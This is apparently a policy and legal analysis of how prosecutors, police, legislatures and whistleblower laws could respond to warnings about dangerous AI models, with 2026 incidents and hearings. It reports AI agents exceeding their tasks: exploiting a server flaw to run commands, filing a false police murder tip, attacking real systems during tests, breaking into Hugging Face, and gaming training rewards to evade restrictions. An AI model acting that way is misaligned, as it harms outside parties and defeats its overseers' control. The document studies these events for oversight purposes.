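| Weapons offences | Knowingly developing or possessing a weapon, or giving instructions while intending or knowing that someone will use them in a crime | A model guides a user towards a biological weapon | The user is the obvious culprit, and a model's ability to help is not a crime |
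| False statements to the government | Knowledge that the statement is false, and wilfulness | An agent files official forms with invented facts | The developer may not know that the agent filed anything |

Unauthorised access is the offence closest to the incidents of 2026. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to enter part of a computer system does not commit this crime by entering it for a bad reason. A public web form is open to anyone, so an agent that fills one in with nonsense has probably not committed this offence.

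The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) fall on both sides of that line. In one, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes it, a Claude model used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server, which looks like unauthorised access. Lawyers could argue either way about another case, in which a model used the access that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor to obtain data the agency charges for.

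The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 likewise requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. The Act also makes it a crime to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, which comes closer than the US statute to punishing the release of a dangerous model. A developer that had trained its model to refuse hacking requests would have a good argument against that charge.

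### The problem of intent

All the offences in the table depend on what somebody knew or intended. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court cannot convict it, and the prosecutor has to find a human or company that had the required knowledge or intent.

Holding a person responsible is easy if a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank. Federal law treats anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if he had committed it himself, and the agent is just a tool. It is much harder if someone sets a lawful task and the agent commits an offence while doing it, as in the university case. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), the model was working on a scientific analysis and looked for another way to finish after the university's public tool returned an error. Anthropic had asked only for the calculation.

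Researchers can examine what a model seems to have believed, but this is of limited help to a prosecutor because a court would ask what the staff believed. In four earlier evaluations, Claude models reached real systems because of a configuration mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A human contractor told the same might have a defence. Anthropic found that one model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make the truth plainer, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. That result is worrying, but if the staff thought the test was disconnected from the internet, they did not intend a break-in.

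The defence gets weaker each time, and after a summer of such disclosures, a developer that connects the same kind of test to the internet can hardly claim that it never foresaw the result. Even so, recklessness alone doesn't satisfy the main US computer crime statute. A hacker can be guilty of causing damage recklessly, but only if he got in intentionally. Prosecutors might instead rely on wilful blindness, a doctrine under which courts treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The employee's report could matter here even if the police do nothing with it at first, because a dated warning that the agents are likely to attack outside systems would make it difficult for her managers to say later that they didn't know.

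A US company is also generally liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit, so the prosecutor usually still needs an employee with the required intent. An AI agent does not count, because in law an "agent" is a person or an organisation. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a prosecutor can instead prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. That rule would fit a developer that kept using its agents after seeing them break rules for months, although the prosecutor would still need to show that an employee had performed the criminal act by setting the agent to work.

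Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but American officials have talked as if it did not. The Super Intelligence Force called the October incidents "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the force, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". This is a reasonable principle for civil claims, which often require only carelessness, but it is wrong as a description of criminal law. A nonprofit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, a suit that OpenAI calls meritless.

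### The route a report takes

Under a 2022 version of the FBI's public guidance, anyone who knows of an imminent danger to a person should call 911 or the local police. People can send tips about federal crimes, suspected terrorism and threats to national security to the National Threat Operations Center at any hour, by online form or telephone. They can also contact an FBI field office. Reports of ransomware, phishing and online fraud go to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

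A company that discovers an AI agent in its servers while the break-in is still going on would do better to telephone the nearest FBI field office, which has agents who specialise in computer crime, and to send IC3 a written complaint as well. IC3 alone is a slow way to get help. It collects and analyses complaints, of which it received about 860,000 in 2024, and passes some to investigators.

The employee has a harder choice because the FBI has no category specifically for a model that deceives its developer. The closest is "Threats to national security". If the threat centre forwards her tip, a field office decides how far to pursue it. The Attorney General's 2008 guidelines let agents open an assessment without any evidence of a crime, then read public records and interview people who agree to talk. Agents need a factual basis for suspecting a crime or a threat to national security before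 they can open a full investigation and seek a search warrant. Her report could therefore lead quite easily to a conversation with her, but it could lead to a search of her employer's premises only if she supplied evidence of an offence. She would commit a crime if she knowingly lied to the FBI, but not if she made an honest mistake.

Developers and users of AI systems can separately choose to share technical details of attacks and vulnerabilities with CISA. Its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook (January 2025) explains how to do this and includes checklists of what to send. CISA can warn other possible victims and help a company repair its systems, but it is not a police force, so a victim who wants an investigation must also tell the FBI.

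Britain and Australia have similar arrangements, with an emergency number for danger to life and a national service for reporting cybercrime online.

### How police sort true reports from false ones

A police force that receives a warning about AI first has to decide whether to believe it. The Philadelphia police faced an unusual version of this problem in 2026, when an AI system sent them a false tip about a real murder. Anthropic had set one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, in which the supposed witness recalled "someone matching the description"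 near the street named on the page.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* says the model was told to stop before the final step. Search Engine Journal says that instruction came from a different test, which fits Anthropic's wording better. This affects who is to blame, because in the more likely version the model broke no explicit rule and the people who wrote the rules had left a gap.

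In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing you have none. A human prankster who sent the same message would probably have committed this offence. But nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip. Based on the transcript, the company believes the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change that view. FOX 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* reports that the police were working with the city's law department. None of the coverage from October mentions a criminal charge.

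The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. According to the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), Anthropic had discovered it on 28 September. ITmedia dates the notification to 8 October, after the company had finished its technical checks. The department called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic did not know about the tip for about 72 of the 81 days, so most of the delay came from poor monitoring, and a stricter reporting deadline would have saved nine days at most.

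The tip did no damage because the website's email system marked it as spam. Normally, a person reviews each tip before anyone forwards it for investigation. "A tip is a lead to assess — not an established fact", the department said in a statement quoted in Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*. A reviewer would have had good reasons to doubt this tip, because the writer asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields blank, and mentioned a description although the page described no suspect.

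No reviewer saw any of this, and officials did not explain why the message went to spam. The outcome is weak evidence that the city's safeguards work, though the city presented it as a success for them. The same filter could discard a true anonymous message, and an insider who fears for her job may well write anonymously.

US courts have limited what the police can do with anonymous tips. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found the gun, but the Supreme Court held the search unlawful. The caller had accurately described someone anybody could see, but had given the police no way to test the claim about the gun. The court left open whether a report of something much more dangerous, such as a bomb, might justify a search on less evidence. A report of an AI model that could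 kill many people might fall into the same category, but police would have more trouble recognising such a model than a bomb.

A report about a dangerous model therefore needs details that an officer without technical training can check. The employee could give her name and job, the date of a test, and the name of a colleague who saw the result. Copies of the logs would help an expert later, but not the person who first decides whether to pass the report on.

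Police will find it harder to sort reports if the number grows. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), citing Axios, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models took problematic steps. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. If police received 20,000 such reports and spent an hour on each, the work would take ten officers a year.

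AI systems may also send more reports themselves. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* describes experiments in which Anthropic's models tried to contact the police when users asked for help with something that might be illegal. It predicts that law enforcement and legislators would want to keep this behaviour once they knew of it. The Philadelphia case suggests they should be careful, because a model that can contact the police can also send them a convincing false report.

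### What a warrant can do to a model

Police with a warrant can enter a building, search it and take evidence or equipment used in a crime. An ordinary search warrant does not require a company to stop training or running a model. This limit matters more for AI than for most evidence, because a model is a set of files that the developer can copy. If copies run in three data centres and officers remove the servers from one, the other two might keep the service running, only more slowly.

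Location is also a problem, because a federal magistrate judge can usually authorise searches only in his or her own district. There are exceptions, including for some hacking investigations that cover five or more districts. If a cloud company holds the files, investigators can compel it to hand over data from anywhere in the country, and since 2018 US law has also covered data that American providers store abroad. The FBI could get a copy of the model's weights to examine this way, but the other copies would keep running, and the FBI would have to protect its copy of a dangerous model from thieves.

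A judge can authorise the FBI to delete code in many places at once. In April 2021, a federal court in Texas let the FBI remotely remove malicious code that hackers had left on hundreds of servers across the United States. A judge would probably want much stronger grounds before letting the FBI erase a frontier model, because the model belongs to its developer rather than to an intruder, and customers are using most of its copies lawfully.

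A court could also order the developer to help. In 2016 a judge told Apple to write software that would let the FBI into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so no higher court decided how far such orders can go. Australia's parliament created a stronger power in 2021, for an initial five years. Federal police could get a warrant to alter or delete data to frustrate a serious offence, but they still had to suspect an offence.

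Officers don't need a warrant to enter a building when they reasonably believe that someone inside needs urgent help, and British police can similarly enter to save life. These rules fit a data centre badly because the people in danger are usually somewhere else.

### Are the police the wrong recipient?

Critics of going to the police can point out that a technical hazard is seldom a crime and that seizing equipment is a clumsy way to deal with software. Police action could also do harm, for example if officers cut the power to a data centre and disconnected a hospital that rents servers in the same building.

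The police are on call day and night and can force their way into a building. CISA also takes reports at all hours, and California's Office of Emergency Services staffs a warning centre around the clock, but neither can force entry. The EU's AI Office can impose fines but has no officers to send. In California, SB 53 lets a developer meet its 24-hour duty to report imminent danger by telling the police.

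The reply is persuasive when the danger has a physical location. If a model is helping a particular user make a weapon, the police can find the user, search the house and remove the materials, and no AI regulator could do this faster. If the danger is the model itself, entering a building achieves much less. An employee with evidence of a hazard but not of a crime should normally go to the Attorney General or another regulator first.

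At three in the morning, the police can also telephone the developer, without needing any special power, and insist on speaking to the engineer on duty, who can stop the model properly in minutes. This might work well if the model's behaviour has surprised the company. It would not help the employee, whose managers already know what she knows and have decided to carry on.

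## What can legislators do with a warning?

Legislators can compel people to testify and hand over documents, question a company in public, and change the law, but they cannot order a developer to switch off a model immediately. Unlike the police, a committee can start asking questions without suspecting an offence, which helps an employee who has found a hazard but no crime. The main weakness is that no legislator has a duty to read what the employee sends. In 2026, most members of Congress who wanted to act on warnings about AI were in the minority party and could do little more than write letters.

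### Subpoenas and hearings

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents. In Congress, only committees and subcommittees can issue one, usually on the chair's authority or by majority vote, so members of the minority party can only ask for testimony or documents. On 10 August 2026, Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). Members also sent separate letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies had no legal duty to answer them. The Next Web reported that 29 members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic.

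A committee could subpoena the test logs of the employee's model and the messages in which her managers discussed her concern. It would have to connect the subpoena to possible legislation. The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress can compel evidence it needs to make laws, and in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that it cannot expose people's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. An inquiry into models that deceive their monitors would easily meet this requirement. If the committee didn't understand the logs, it could ask the testers at CAISI, who cannot demand such documents themselves, to explain them.

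Enforcing a congressional subpoena can be slow. Defying one is a crime with a maximum sentence of one year, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. It prosecuted Steve Bannon, who refused to cooperate with the committee investigating the 2021 attack on the Capitol, and declined to prosecute Mark Meadows, who had cooperated in part. A committee can sue instead. The House sued in 2019 to make Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, testify, and he did so almost two years later, after a settlement. A developer could train and replace several models in that time. Still, most companies appear when a committee asks, because a public refusal looks bad.

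A hearing also puts a company's statements on the record. Lying under oath is a crime, so a spokesperson has to be more careful in front of a committee than in a press release. Employees who know the facts can hear what she claims.

### Testimony and confidentiality agreements

AI developers commonly have their staff sign confidentiality agreements. Such an agreement generally does not excuse a witness from obeying a subpoena, and American courts are reluctant to punish someone for testimony that the law required. A witness who testifies voluntarily has less certain protection, so lawyers sometimes ask a committee to send a "friendly" subpoena to a witness who is already willing to talk.

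Members of Congress have stronger protection than their sources. Under the Constitution, no one can sue or prosecute them for what they say in a debate or hearing. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. An employee who gave a senator test logs would not have this immunity. SB 53 protects safety staff who report to a federal authority, which could include a congressional committee but not a city council. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would protect AI workers nationwide.

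A company cannot sue a witness over evidence given to a committee of the British House of Commons. In 2018 one such committee obtained internal Facebook documents from a businessman who was visiting London, even though a Californian court had sealed them. The committee published the documents the following month.

### Why a legislature cannot switch a model off

A federal law needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers if he vetoes it. Congress can move fast when nearly everyone agrees, as it did when it authorised military force within a week of the attacks of September 2001. Such agreement would be harder to reach on a warning about an AI system, because members who can't interpret the evidence themselves would hear the developer's experts dispute it.

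The closest precedent for a law against a single product is the TikTok law of 2024. Congress gave the app's Chinese owner about nine months to sell it or leave the American market. The owner argued that this was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. It lost in court, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement after the deadline. An AI developer could expect at least as much time, but a dangerous model might need to be stopped within hours. The more realistic course is to pass a law in advance that gives an official the power to act in an emergency, as several pending bills would. A committee chair can also ask a company to pause, but the company can refuse.

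### Jacob Coxon's warning

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on the social network X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a scientist still working at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

Legislators responded within days. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) describes a broader reaction than earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff received. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risks. Thune had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", so the bill did not originate with Coxon.

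Ten House members from both parties sent another letter, asking their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They pointed out that OpenAI had not known for roughly a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and concluded that Congress could not rely on companies to choose which incidents to disclose. Johnson had already said on television that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He cancelled a day of votes that week, and the House left early for a recess that lasted until after the November elections.

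The companies moved more than Congress did. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that days after Coxon spoke out, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed that development needed to slow down. It is hard to say how much he influenced them, since the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed the industry. But they agreed before he had testified to any legislature.

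The New York City Council was the first public body to question Coxon at length. Its speaker, Julie Menin, invited him to a hearing on 5 October that lasted nearly ten hours. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that it was the first hearing since 2022 to involve all 51 members. Coxon came voluntarily, while two other former insiders, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena. Stan doesn't explain the difference. Kokotajlo and Turner may have been willing to testify but wanted the legal cover of a subpoena, or they may have been reluctant.

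Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI if companies continued on their current path, and that this could end in extinction. According to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, he explained that developers don't know how to stop models from forming their own goals and lack the safeguards to stop them acting on those goals. More concretely, he told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Kokotajlo said the companies were bad, and getting worse, at spotting misaligned models, meaning those with goals their developers did not intend. Turner said he sent Google DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. He said Google signed the deal while its senior policy staff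 were still reviewing his proposals.

The claim about unchecked code is probably the most useful of these, because a legislature could test it by demanding the companies' review records. The probability of losing control is a judgement, which a legislature can't verify by subpoena. Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer was right that the exact number matters little if every plausible value is too high. But she also said that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control, so the council could have asked to see OpenAI's case for its newest model.

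### How the council used its subpoena power

The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people after Menin's office warned that it might subpoena them. SpaceXAI stayed away even after it received a subpoena. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* reports that the company agreed to appear on 16 October after Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The council got its witness in 11 days, far faster than the House got McGahn.

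It learned something, but not much. Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that the company's representative said it focused on safety, while Devin Kim, one of its first employees, testified that it had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable output. The representative avoided discussing why the company had dismissed Kim. Menin said that she had produced sexualised pictures of herself within seconds using the company's Grok model. She could check the company's claim because the product was public and the fault was visible, but she could not have checked in the same way whether an unreleased model was concealing its reasoning.

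The council was considering ten bills, with measures including independent validation of some AI systems before use in the city, a way for people to shut systems down, and a share of any fines for whistleblowers who report violations. Coxon thought shutdown switches might help in the short term but would not be enough without a slowdown in frontier model development. The bills were still pending in mid-October. A city can do little about a model that a company trains in another state, so the council may be more useful as a place to speak. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that, before the hearing, Menin invited any current or former employee to come forward "either on the record or confidentially".

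### The Axios report of 24 November

Seven weeks later, more than two dozen people went to a journalist instead, telling Axios that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK, keeping a model under control had been difficult or at times impossible in some tests. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* gives reinforcement learning as one reason. Developers use this method to reward models for passing tests, and advanced models can learn to game the rewards and get around their restrictions. The insiders were debating whether to halt training and whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only.

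Representative Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees, and Senator Schatz objected to waiting until 2027. Neither could make a committee act, because Republicans still ran both chambers. Both companies replied that they might slow down, but neither promised to stop training. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model in order to strengthen security.

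The accounts of the Axios report give no reason why the insiders went to the press, and some of these insiders may also have told a public body in confidence. The closest thing to evidence is a complaint in Tom's Hardware that executives had become "out of touch with the severity of safety risks". That explains why employees might give up on their managers, but not why they would bypass the California Attorney General, who can at least protect some of them from retaliation.

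The sources had plausible reasons to go to a journalist instead of officials. A journalist can combine two dozen accounts into one story that is harder to dismiss, and can conceal who supplied each part. Some of the sources wanted all training to stop, and it isn't clear that any official who receives reports could order that. Congress also seemed unpromising because the Speaker preferred to leave the rules to the industry. But anonymity makes oversight harder, since a committee can't call witnesses whose names it doesn't know, and many journalists would refuse to identify them. The committee could subpoena the companies' records or offer to hear the employees in private. A private hearing would suit people who fear for their jobs better than the public appearance Casar had in mind.

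### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Controlling the committees will give them subpoena power, which incoming chairs have promised to use. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

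AI safety will have to compete for the committees' time. The planned investigations also cover chip exports, data centres, surveillance, the White House's ties to industry and Musk's businesses. When the Axios report appeared, Casar had to argue that it was as important as the previous day's news about Nvidia, the chip maker, which had just reinstated its chief executive after a scandal. Who would lead an inquiry is also undecided. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Without a special committee, an employee with one set of test logs may have to choose among several committees that each want part of the subject.

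Members of both parties have set up a less formal body, the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It launched on 19 November with three co-chairs, the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans. After a serious incident, the caucus plans to bring together developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and suggest responses, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). This could save days when few members understand what has happened.

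However, a caucus is a voluntary group and cannot issue subpoenas. If a developer declines to attend a briefing or leaves out the worst part, the caucus can only pass its doubts to a committee. The caucus's plans don't mention taking reports from insiders, but an employee can still write to a co-chair.

### How few bills have reached a vote

The new Democratic majority can investigate without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass one. Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", and if he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and, on the current count, 31 in the House to override him.

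Before the election, Congress made little progress even on AI bills with support from both parties. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They split up the draft, which would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that 11 bills carrying most of the package passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet".

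The FRONTIER Act, the bill most relevant to the employee, had not got even that far. Introduced in July, it would require developers of frontier models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews. Its authors disagree over how far it should override state laws. The original package would have blocked state rules on how companies build models for three years, and Trahan's office said that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version would preserve more state law, but losing Obernolte would make it harder to win 60 votes in the Senate.

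State legislatures have done more. They passed the three frontier safety laws, and in September California enacted the first state rules on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. But the legislators behind the three laws have not treated them as enough. When OpenAI unveiled its GPT-6 Astra model, they called on the leading companies to agree voluntarily to pace development, with independent checks, until safety research catches up, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

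## What happens to people who report, and do their reports work?

People who report wrongdoing often suffer for it, and nobody has measured how often reports about dangerous AI succeed. Most of the evidence comes from other industries. Beri and Baker (2026) found in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that more than half of the 30 well-known whistleblowers they studied suffered retaliation. Staff at AI developers now have some legal protection in California and the EU, but it depends on where they work and what they report. A US bill that would protect them nationwide was still pending in November 2026.

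### Why insiders stay silent

AI developers have used two kinds of contract that discourage reporting. A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal what she learned at work. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company, even if she relies only on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the witnesses at the New York hearing, faced a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned) by refusing to sign the lifelong agreement. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

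The law gave him little help because most American whistleblower laws protect people who report rule violations, and the risks that worried him weren't illegal.

In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking about the risks they saw. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to create an anonymous channel for reporting concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. This would make the press a last resort for reporting, which no US law on AI has yet done.

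Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC in the same year, as Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* recounts. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's approval before staff disclosed anything to federal authorities, and made staff give up any whistleblower reward. The SEC was a clever choice of recipient because its rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report securities violations. The complainants therefore had to show only that the contracts broke an existing rule, not that any AI model was dangerous.

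OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. The SEC usually investigates in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how much the complaint contributed to the change. The complaint also reached Congress, where Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements and later introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

Better contracts don't remove the fear of dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if OpenAI's account is true, her former colleagues may conclude that raising concerns could get them dismissed too.

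### What California protects

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make developers more transparent. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had requested the report, signed SB 53 three months after it appeared. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened the safeguards.

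When a catastrophic danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only safety staff who report it. Other employees depend on California's older whistleblower law, which covers violations. But SB 53 gave developers new duties, so these employees now have more violations they can report. An engineer with no safety role can tell the state that her employer has published a misleading claim about catastrophic risk, ignored its own safety framework or failed to report an incident. SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to stop safety staff from making protected disclosures, which addresses much of the 2024 dispute.

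*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, finds that it is not yet clear how many people count as safety staff under the law. A court could read the phrase to include most employees whose work relates to safety, or only the few who deal with catastrophic risks. The law leaves out contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. It also doesn't protect the staff of outside evaluators, whether they make a report or help a government investigation.

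The danger also has to be large and of a certain kind. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and LawAI points out that this wording implies a danger to 49 people isn't grave enough for a report. The deaths have to come from a single incident, so a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate accidents may not qualify. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out doesn't qualify either. Early evidence about a model is rarely enough to estimate casualties this precisely. An employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, not proof, but she might still keep quiet if she can't tell whether her concern meets the threshold.

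An employee can lose protection by reporting to the wrong recipient. The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports, but SB 53 does not list it among the recipients for safety staff. An employee who writes to it about a hazard may be unprotected, though the older law covers one who writes about a violation. SB 53's list includes any "federal authority", but LawAI doubts that this covers members of Congress. SB 53 also does not expressly protect anyone who warns the public, even if the danger is imminent.

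Confidentiality protections are also incomplete. LawAI found no requirement in SB 53 for outside recipients to keep a reporter's name secret. An older California statute requires the Attorney General to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential, but only during the initial review. Inside the company, the law does not forbid managers from working out who used the anonymous channel, which may not be difficult if only a dozen people had access to the test results. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could also use the internal channel properly and still have no retaliation claim, because using the channel requires only good faith, while winning a claim also requires showing reasonable cause.

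If the company punishes her, she can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. Once she shows that her report contributed to her firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. This rule helps her because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. The state's fine is a much smaller threat. It is at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

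### Protection in Europe

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects many more people than California's SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff. It also protects colleagues who help a whistleblower and relatives who might face retaliation at work. LawAI thinks leaving relatives out of SB 53 deters people in the Bay Area from reporting, because both members of a couple there often work in AI.

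The Directive protects a person who reasonably believed that her information was true and concerned a breach that had happened or was very likely to. She may go straight to a public authority, including an EU body such as the AI Office, without telling her employer first. National authorities normally have to acknowledge a report within seven days and explain what they have done within three months, or six in justified cases. The Directive also protects her if she goes public after they fail to take appropriate action in that time, or immediately because of an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Contracts can't waive these rights.

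The Directive's main limitation is that it only protects reports of legal breaches. An employee who thinks an unreleased model is dangerous would still have to argue that its developer had failed in some duty under the AI Act, and companies can dispute whether the Act covers such models at all. Protection also varies in strength because each member state writes the Directive into its own law. Some did so years late, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five of them, including Germany.

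National law can go further than the Directive. Irish law protects workers who disclose that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken a rule, which could help staff at OpenAI's Dublin office. British law, which no longer has to follow the Directive, has a similar rule that could help staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. But British law protects reports to bodies on an official list more readily than reports to anyone else, and no regulator on the list has general responsibility for frontier models. On paper, an insider who fears a danger that breaks no law may therefore be better protected in Dublin or London than in San Francisco.

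### Federal law and the stalled bill

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies, but two narrower statutes could help AI workers. A 2016 law shields people from liability for revealing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It would protect an employee who hands over internal test logs as evidence of a violation, but probably not one who reports a danger she knows is legal.

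The other statute covers federal contractors. The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026) explains that Congress first expanded protection for defence contractors' staff and later extended it to all government contracts. The statute protects disclosures of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" as well as violations of law related to a contract. Several AI developers sell to the federal government, so some of their employees may already have more protection than they realise. But a court might require a close link between the danger and the government's contract, which would be hard to show for a model that no agency has used.

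Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove much of this uncertainty. He introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties (US Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would protect people who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger". Sayidali and colleagues note that federal courts have applied this danger standard to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. A model likely to injure ten people could meet it but would not meet California's standard.

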